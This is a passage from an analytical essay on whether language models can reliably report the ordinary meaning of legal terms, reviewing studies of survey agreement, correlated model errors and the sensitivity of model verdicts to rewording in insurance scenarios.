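GPT-4 was superhuman only in the sense that its ratings were better than one person's, which matters when the alternative is a single judge's feeling about a word. A handful of people could match its ratings, so it fell short of representing the whole public, which Judge Newsom's argument suggests a model can do. GPT-4 is an old model by now, and it may well take more people to match newer ones. Rating a word is also different from deciding what it covers, since knowing how concrete "vehicle" is doesn't help anyone decide whether a canoe is one.

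Researchers could apply the same idea to Tobia's survey. When the public is evenly divided about an object, the percentage from a random sample of ten people will typically be off by about 16 points, and the percentage from 73 people by about six. A model that was typically off by eight points on such objects would be about as accurate as a random sample of 40 people. A judge would learn much more from that comparison than from a p-value. Kruse does not report the average size of his model's errors, so readers can't make the comparison for his results.

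### Near the average, with less variety

More recent comparisons use many models but mostly concern legal judgments rather than the meanings of nouns. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) repeated three published experiments on how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, with models in place of the participants. The models reproduced some surprising patterns. For example, they rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair, as people do. But they were better at identifying what matters to people than at judging how much it matters. If this is also true of word meaning, a judge who consults a model could learn that a job's purpose affects whether people call it landscaping, but get a wrong estimate of how many people would call Snell's job landscaping.

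Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions about amounts, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. Each model answered each question 20 times. About half of the people, like the models, gave the amount they thought legally reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they thought ideal.

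The models' typical answers were often close to people's. The median answer for how long a traffic stop should take was 12 minutes for people and 15 for models. But the median answer for how long the government can detain an immigrant before removing them from the country was 10 days for people and 90 for models, so Patel and colleagues are too generous when they say that the models' averages were never wildly different. The models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants than to those of other participants.

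The clearest difference was in how much the answers varied. The spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, and the models usually varied less. Nearly all of their answers about the landlord were exactly 24 hours, so a judge who asked 26 models would conclude that there is a settled rule, although people's views vary. The models' narrower spread supports Lee and Egbert's objection to treating repeated answers from a chatbot as if they came from different people.

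Patel and colleagues also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and found significant differences on 23 of the 25 questions. On one of those 23, about how much medical detail patients want to hear from their doctors, the largest gap between the two sets of answers was .17. Kruse's largest gap was almost the same, .16, but his p-value was .915. The results differ because Patel and colleagues compared more than 700 individual answers on that question, while Kruse compared two lists of 25 percentages.

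### When models are wrong together

Newsom put his question about "physically restrained" to three chatbots and found their agreement reassuring. Agreement is less reassuring if different models make the same mistakes. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) tested whether they do by hiding one clause in each of 119 recent commercial contracts and having six models choose what it said from four options.

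The models were right 87 percent of the time. In a smaller test with three contracts, they scored 88 percent, ordinary readers 55 percent and lawyers 59 percent. This is strong evidence that current models can work out a missing contract term better than people can. But the correct answer was what two companies had agreed, not how the public understands a word, so these results aren't evidence about ordinary meaning.

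The models tended to get the same contracts wrong, with an average correlation of .54 between pairs of models. All six missed the same five contracts, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. If their mistakes had been unrelated and every contract equally hard, the chance of all six missing even one contract in common would have been less than one in a thousand. Some contracts are harder than others, which explains part of the overlap.

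The models were also less accurate on unusual contract clauses. Arbel and Hoffman had a model classify the hidden clauses by whether they followed the usual practice. The tested models were right about 94 percent of the time on clauses that followed it and about 60 percent of the time on clauses that departed from it. All five clauses that every model missed were classified as reversing the usual practice. Models that have learned the same conventions will tend to make the same mistake about an unusual case, and the disputes that reach a court are often about unusual cases.

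In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) also found that models tend to err together. A majority vote raised accuracy from 61 to about 65 percent for models, and from 55 to 61 percent for people. Voting also amplified some shared biases. Only a minority of models showed a gender-related bias on their own, but the models' combined answers were significantly biased.

Arbel and Hoffman conclude that consulting several models helps to replicate a result and gives the other side something to challenge, but does not independently verify the result. By that standard, the answers Newsom got from three chatbots are stronger evidence than one answer would be, but weaker than three independent opinions.

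### Predicting an answer and explaining a meaning

The two methods that came closest to Tobia's survey, Engel and McAdams's last prompt and Kruse's simulation, both use the model to predict how many people will say that something, such as a canoe, is a vehicle. The model doesn't define "vehicle" or judge whether a canoe is one in either method.

Predicting how the public will use a word and defining it are different skills. An experienced pollster might predict that about half the public will call a canoe a vehicle without being able to define "vehicle", while a lexicographer might write an excellent definition and guess the percentage badly. Similarly, after GPT-3.5 gave good definitions of "vehicle", its classifications of the objects were no closer to the public's than before.

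A model can also predict survey results from information unrelated to how people use the word, such as the results of an earlier survey, or the fact that some participants click at random and many people dislike extreme answers. The argument from scale requires that the model can describe the usage it has learned, and an accurate prediction doesn't show that it can.

A prediction is arguably closer than a definition to what judges say they want, but it comes without a reason that the losing side could dispute. The judge must also decide how many people are enough. Tobia tried thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 percent and didn't endorse any of them. A bicycle, at 67 percent, is a vehicle only under the 50 percent threshold.

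The prediction may also change when the prompt mentions a particular rule. When Engel and McAdams added to GPT-3.5's prompt that the question arose from a rule against vehicles in a park, its confidence fell for almost every object. That change is plausible, but Tobia's participants judged "vehicle" on its own, with no mention of a park, so the survey can't show whether people would have reacted the same way.

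One great advantage of a prediction over a definition is that a court can check it by asking people. Newsom dismissed surveys as wildly impractical, and Arbel cites an estimate that each one costs the federal government $65,000. But Patel and colleagues paid their 500 participants an average of $12.57 an hour for a survey that took less than seven minutes. That is about $1.40 a person, or $700 in total, excluding the website's fees and the researchers' time. At that price, a court could ask a few hundred people in Alabama about trampolines and landscaping and compare their answers with the model's prediction.

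## Whether answers survive rewording

A court that has no survey to compare a model with can still ask the model the same question in different words. If the model's answers reflect what "landscaping" means, it should give the same answer to "Is installing a trampoline landscaping?" and "Do you agree that installing a trampoline is landscaping?" If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and the court can tell this without knowing what the word means.

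In *Deleon*, Judge Newsom asked the same question many times rather than rewording it. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation between repeated answers, but the wording can still affect the answer.

Rewording a question tests consistency only if the two versions are equivalent. A model can answer yes to "Can installing a trampoline be landscaping?" and no to "Is it typically landscaping?" without contradicting itself, because the first is only about whether it is ever landscaping. Even consistent answers to equivalent questions can be wrong.

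### Paraphrases by the thousand

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the law professor Jonathan Choi took five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Interpretation* and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each, compared with 20 in the earlier test. According to *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026), Choi then measured how much probability models gave each of the two possible answers. These probabilities depended considerably on the wording, across different models, training methods and ways of converting a model's output into a verdict.

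Rewording a question can change a model's probabilities without changing its verdict. Suppose a model gives one side's reading a probability of .95 under one paraphrase and .60 under another. The same side wins both times, despite the large change. If the probabilities are .52 and .48, the change is tiny but the other side wins. A judge who reports only the verdict needs to know how often it flips. But Arbel and Hoffman also want courts to ask how confident the model is, and a confidence that falls from .95 to .60 with the phrasing isn't much use.

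Choi's paraphrases also have a weakness, because they changed the whole scenario, including the disputed term. Purushothama and colleagues point out that some of the changes were substantial. If a paraphrase replaced "landscaping" with "yard work", the question would be about a different expression, and a different answer could be right.

Waldon and colleagues took Newsom's questions about "landscaping" and "physically restrained" and looked for small edits that would make a chatbot give the opposite verdict. Extremely subtle changes, of a kind that a judge might make by accident, were enough. The researchers call this danger "prejudiced prompting".

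The two reversals prove that rewording a question can reverse a model's answer, but somebody went looking for them, so they don't show how often a judge would use such a wording by accident. To estimate that, we need many questions, reworded in the same few ways by someone who isn't trying to get a particular answer.

### Nine ways to ask about one claim

Purushothama and colleagues ran this kind of test with scenarios from an earlier survey, reported in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation* (2023). For that survey, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues wrote 46 stories about insurance claims, each in three versions: one where they expected most people to say the policy covers the damage, one where they expected most people to say it doesn't, and a controversial one. In one story, Tom's policy covers damage from winds of at least 55 miles an hour. In the first version, a strong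 wind damages his roof. In the second, the wind is blowing, but Tom damages the roof himself when his phone startles him and he drops a toolbox. In the controversial version, the wind drives waves from a lake into his house. The survey kept answers from 1,338 native English speakers in the United States, who each judged three scenarios.

Purushothama and colleagues turned the resulting 138 scenarios into prompts. In each, they instructed the model to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand one particular term, then asked for a verdict, using nine forms of the question. They ran 15 models at temperature zero and counted whichever verdict was more probable at the start of the reply as the model's answer.

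In another scenario, Belinda's home insurance covers damage from water that suddenly and unexpectedly flows from "an internal source", such as a burst pipe. She is a sculptor, and she fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and the paint seeps through the floor and damages the walls. The table shows the nine forms, slightly shortened, and the reply that would count as "covered" in each. The last column gives each form's share of the verdicts that went against the majority of the same model's verdicts on the same scenario. It covers all 138 scenarios and all 15 models.

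| Question about Belinda | Reply that means "covered" | Share of minority verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Is she covered, yes or no? | Yes | 3% |
| Is she covered, no or yes? | Yes | 5% |
| Is she not covered? | No | 8% |
| Do you agree that she is covered? | Yes | 8% |
| Do you agree that she is not covered? | No | 17% |
| Do you disagree that she is covered? | No | 21% |
| Do you disagree that she is not covered? | Yes | 15% |
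| A. She is covered. B. She is not covered. | A | 14% |
| A. She is not covered. B. She is covered. | B | 8% |

A model with a settled view of Belinda's claim would change its reply from row to row but keep the same verdict. But in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the nine forms produced both verdicts. Asking Llama 70B whether it agreed that someone was not covered, rather than that they were covered, changed its rate of "covered" verdicts by 44 percentage points in the base model and 46 in the post-trained one.

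Purushothama and colleagues warn that this invites lawyers to go "prompt shopping" for a wording that suits their client.

### Models that always say yes

Some of the models gave the same verdict on nearly every scenario, although the figure of 2,061 makes the models look changeable. Purushothama and colleagues compare such models to stopped clocks. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 gave the same verdict on at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, including three that gave it on all 138.

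A model that says "yes" to every yes-or-no question, and always picks the same letter when it has options, will fail this test. In the table, "yes" means "covered" in four of the seven yes-or-no forms and "not covered" in the other three. The same letter means "covered" in one of the two lettered forms and "not covered" in the other. This model would therefore split five to four on every scenario without reading any of them. The smallest post-trained Llama, with a billion parameters, split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios.

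For models like that, the mixed verdicts mean they can't do the task at all. This is a good reason not to consult them about insurance, but it is weak evidence about whether a capable chatbot gives steady answers, because many of the models were small, and apart from GPT-4 they had little or no post-training.

Purushothama and colleagues chose such models because Newsom's case for chatbots rests on the amount of text in pretraining, and they wanted to see what pretraining achieves with little added to it. One comparison does count against the argument from scale. The base version of Llama 8B answered the plain question with "covered" 80 times and "not covered" 58 times. After post-training, it answered "not covered" all 138 times. Post-training added little text compared with pretraining, so the change can't reflect much new information about how people use words.

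GPT-4 is more relevant to judges, although the version tested dates from June 2023. Its verdict changed with the wording of the question in 133 of the 138 scenarios. In 63 of those, only one wording produced a different verdict from the rest, and in another 57 only two did. The double negative, "Do you disagree that she is not covered?", shifted GPT-4's probabilities the most from those it gave for the plain question.

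These counts put an upper limit on GPT-4's accuracy. It gave 1,242 answers, nine for each scenario, and 220 of them differed from its majority answer for the same scenario. If the forms are equivalent and each scenario has one right verdict, at least 220 answers (18 percent) were wrong, even if the majority answer was always right.

GPT-4 gave mixed verdicts on 133 scenarios, including at least 87 of the 92 that were meant to be clear. Some scenarios may not have one right verdict, and a model could reasonably give different verdicts on whether waves count as wind damage, but only 46 scenarios were meant to be controversial.

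GPT-4's answers vary much less without the four forms that caused most of the inconsistency, which are the double negative, the other form with "disagree", the one that asks whether the model agrees that someone is not covered, and the one that lists the "covered" option first. On the remaining five forms, GPT-4 was unanimous in 92 scenarios, and only 51 of its 690 answers, about 7 percent, went against its majority. It was divided on the other 46 scenarios. The number of controversial scenarios is also 46, but they are not necessarily the same ones.

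Leaving those forms out is partly fair, because no judge would ask a chatbot whether it disagrees that Belinda is not covered, and Purushothama and colleagues accept that the double negative is hard for people too. The survey also gives weak evidence that people struggle with exclusions. In two stories about identity theft, the policy stated its exclusions, and people gave similar answers to all three versions, including the one that should have been easy to reject. The respondents never saw the nine forms, so we don't know how consistent they would have been.

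The trouble with lettered options is harder to excuse. Putting "covered" first is an obvious way to write the question and shouldn't confuse a careful reader. A system that understands the scenario and the question should handle all nine forms, even if a tired person would get some wrong.

Accuracy figures alone can hide this kind of inconsistency. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of models on the US law school entrance exam, notes that minor changes in wording can move models' accuracy on reasoning tests by several percentage points. Even with no change in accuracy, a model could contradict itself on 46 of the 138 scenarios if it got 115 right under each of two wordings but made its 23 mistakes on different scenarios each time.

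### How closely the verdicts match people's

To compare the models with the survey, Purushothama and colleagues subtracted each model's probability of "not covered" from its probability of "covered" for each scenario. They then fitted a straight line to predict the percentage of people who said "covered" from this difference. R² measures the fit as the share of the variation in people's answers that the line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

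GPT-4 did best, with an R² of .60 on the plain yes-or-no question. The post-trained Llama 70B reached .52 on the same question, and no other model got above .27 on any form of the question. Llama 70B's answers to the double negative correlated negatively with people's, so it leaned further towards "covered" where fewer people did.

Using GPT-4's probabilities, the fitted line also correctly predicted whether most people would say "covered" in 83 percent of the scenarios, compared with 61 percent for always guessing "covered". The 83 percent slightly overstates GPT-4's accuracy, because the researchers used people's answers to set the cut-off. Their cut-off counts GPT-4 as saying "covered" even when it gave "not covered" a somewhat higher probability, and a judge without a survey couldn't make that adjustment.

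GPT-4 made one of its worst errors on Belinda's claim. It gave "covered" a probability .85 higher than "not covered". With the published slope and cut-off, the fitted line predicts that about 79 percent of people would agree, but 17 percent did, presumably because paint isn't water.

But GPT-4 and the people were answering different questions. People were asked whether the policy covered the claim, whereas GPT-4 was told to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source". A bathtub inside the house is surely an internal source, so if GPT-4 took the instruction literally, it may have answered its question quite well. The same instruction came with every scenario and may explain some of the other mismatches. People could also reply "can't decide", an option GPT-4 didn't have.

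The survey's percentages are also rough. Each of the 1,338 people judged three scenarios, which gave about 29 answers per scenario. When opinion is evenly split, the standard error of a percentage from 29 people is √(.5 × .5 ÷ 29), or about 9 points, so the 95 percent margin is about 18 points either way. If 60 percent of the public would say "covered", most people in a sample of 29 would still disagree about one time in seven.

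Sampling noise can explain a few of GPT-4's apparent mistakes about the majority, but not most of the gap between an R² of .60 and a perfect 1. Suppose the true percentages typically vary by 30 points around their average, a guess based on how differently people answered the three versions. With 9 points of noise added to each, a perfect predictor would still reach an R² of about 900 ÷ (900 + 81), or .92.

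The survey came out in 2023, so some of the models may also have been trained on its data, which would give them an unfair advantage. Purushothama and colleagues haven't ruled this out, but it is less likely for GPT-4, since the version tested dates from June 2023.

Purushothama and colleagues argue that a tool that gets one case in six wrong defeats its purpose. This seems too strict, because judges don't have a perfect alternative. In the survey, 89 percent of people gave the expected answer when the policy was meant to cover the claim, and 72 percent did when it wasn't. A randomly chosen person would therefore give the expected answer about 80 percent of the time on the easy versions, and would presumably match the majority less often on the controversial one. GPT-4, at 83 percent, does about as well as an ordinary person.

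On the controversial versions, people also overestimated how many others shared their view, by 15 percentage points on average. A judge who relies on their own sense of what a word means is likely to overestimate agreement in the same way.

In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Eric Martínez (2025) compared models with judges on real cases that had turned on ordinary meaning. He found that leading models predicted how people understand the language about as well as judges who had relied on dictionaries and rules of interpretation, but no better. Purushothama and colleagues report that, in his results, GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78 percent of the items, and on 83 percent of those where laypeople had a clear majority view. This supports using a model as one aid among several, but not the idea that training on so much text makes a model superhuman at the task.

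Asking for a percentage instead of a verdict didn't work well on these scenarios either, at least with an early model. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues had an older OpenAI model estimate how many people in 100 would think the policy covered each claim. Without examples, 98 percent of its estimates were eighty or ninety, and its R² was .19. Nine worked examples raised the R² to .33. In one scenario, lightning cuts the power, and a man drops a candle on his way to reset the circuit breaker and burns off most of his roof. Only 3 percent of people thought his storm damage cover applied, but even with the examples, the model's most frequent estimate was ninety. Using GPT-4o, Kruse's simulation came much closer to its survey, but it covered only the word "vehicle".

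### Newer models give steadier answers

None of the 15 models was a reasoning model, and the prompts left no room for step-by-step working. Purushothama and colleagues say their results may therefore underestimate what models can do.

Two of them, Purushothama and Schneider, wrote a follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), with Dawson Petersen. They tested GPT-5, with and without reasoning, on scenarios based on the same insurance stories, using fewer forms of the question and newly collected human answers. They report that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in the prompt, but its verdicts still didn't match people's well enough.

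This weakens the claim that rewording changes all models' answers. Purushothama and colleagues conclude that the evidence so far "spectacularly fails to meet the burden of proof". That conclusion is fair for the small models and arguable for GPT-4. On stability alone, it is too harsh for GPT-5 with reasoning, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models.

The follow-up also shows that a model's answers can become more consistent when questions are reworded without coming to agree with people's answers. One possible reason is that the survey measures people's quick readings rather than careful reasoning. People took a median of about three and a quarter minutes to finish it, or roughly a minute per scenario. A model that weighs every phrase of the policy may reach a more defensible verdict than they did and still be wrong about how an ordinary reader understands the policy.

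*When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* found something similar in a different task, classifying legal text. More reasoning made models worse, because they became too critical of ambiguous terms. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it reached only .60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so no model did very well. The task also has legally correct answers rather than popular ones, so the result is only a possible explanation for why GPT-5 departed from the insurance survey.

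The survey may also be part of the problem. People were surprisingly reluctant to say no in the versions that the policy wasn't meant to cover. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues suggest that some of them may have wanted the policyholder to win, or that the researchers had misjudged which cases were clear. If sympathy explains the reluctance, a model that firmly answers that the policy doesn't cover the roof Tom hit with his toolbox is interpreting "wind damage" correctly.

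Patel and colleagues found that, on questions about what is legally reasonable, models appeared to favour governments and companies more than people did. This bias could persist however the questions were reworded.

Reasoning models don't always give stable answers to legal questions, either. Purushothama and colleagues describe a study by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, who gave commercial reasoning models summaries of whole cases and asked which party should win. The answers varied significantly even when the model and the prompt stayed the same. Deciding a case involves much more than interpreting one term, so a model whose verdicts vary might well still be consistent about what "internal source" means.

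### What a steady answer measures

Grimmelmann and colleagues separate these problems into two gaps. The reliability gap is that models don't always give consistent, reproducible answers. The epistemic gap is that even a consistent answer may not measure what its users think it does. Purushothama and colleagues see their rewording test as measuring the reliability gap and their comparison with people as measuring the epistemic gap.

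The reliability gap looks easier to close. GPT-5's results suggest that better models will close much of it, and courts could narrow it further by choosing their wording in advance and reporting the answers to several versions. Using a single fixed prompt, as Kruse's website does, prevents people from trying prompts until they get the answer they want, but it also hides how much the answer depends on the prompt.

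The epistemic gap is more serious. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that the usual reasons for trusting a model, including the size of its training data, how persuasive its answers sound, and measurements of its outputs, do not close it. Arbel and Hoffman quote them as saying that no experiment can show whether such a method gives correct results, because legal meaning has no accessible ground truth.

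If that is right, dictionaries and judges have the same problem, because nobody can check their answers against the true meaning of "landscaping" either. Arbel and Hoffman have long argued that it is fair to compare models with these alternatives, and that a model doesn't need to be perfect, only harder to misuse than they are. Lawyers can also pick whichever dictionary helps their case, but they have a limited number to choose from and unlimited ways to word a prompt.

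The researchers' newer reply is to use a test with a known correct answer. They knew what the companies had agreed in the experiment where models had to work out a hidden contract clause, so they could judge each answer right or wrong. They report that differently trained models kept giving the same answer under various prompts.

They also ran a test that the insurance study lacks. When they changed individual terms elsewhere in the contract, the models' predictions about the hidden clause moved in the direction the new terms implied. A model that gave the same answer whatever the contract contained would fail this test. When the researchers withheld the contract altogether, accuracy fell.

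This is good evidence that the models were reading the contracts. But Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and one-third from the particular contract's language. The test was also about what two companies had agreed, not how the public understands a word.

The same two-sided test would work for ordinary meaning if people also answered the questions. In Belinda's case, a researcher could first reword the question without changing the facts, which should not change a model's verdict. The researcher could then change the scenario so that the tub held water instead of paint, which should make most people think that the policy covers the damage. If the model kept its verdict after the first change and changed it as people did after the second, that would show that its answer depends on what happened to Belinda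 and not on how the question was worded.
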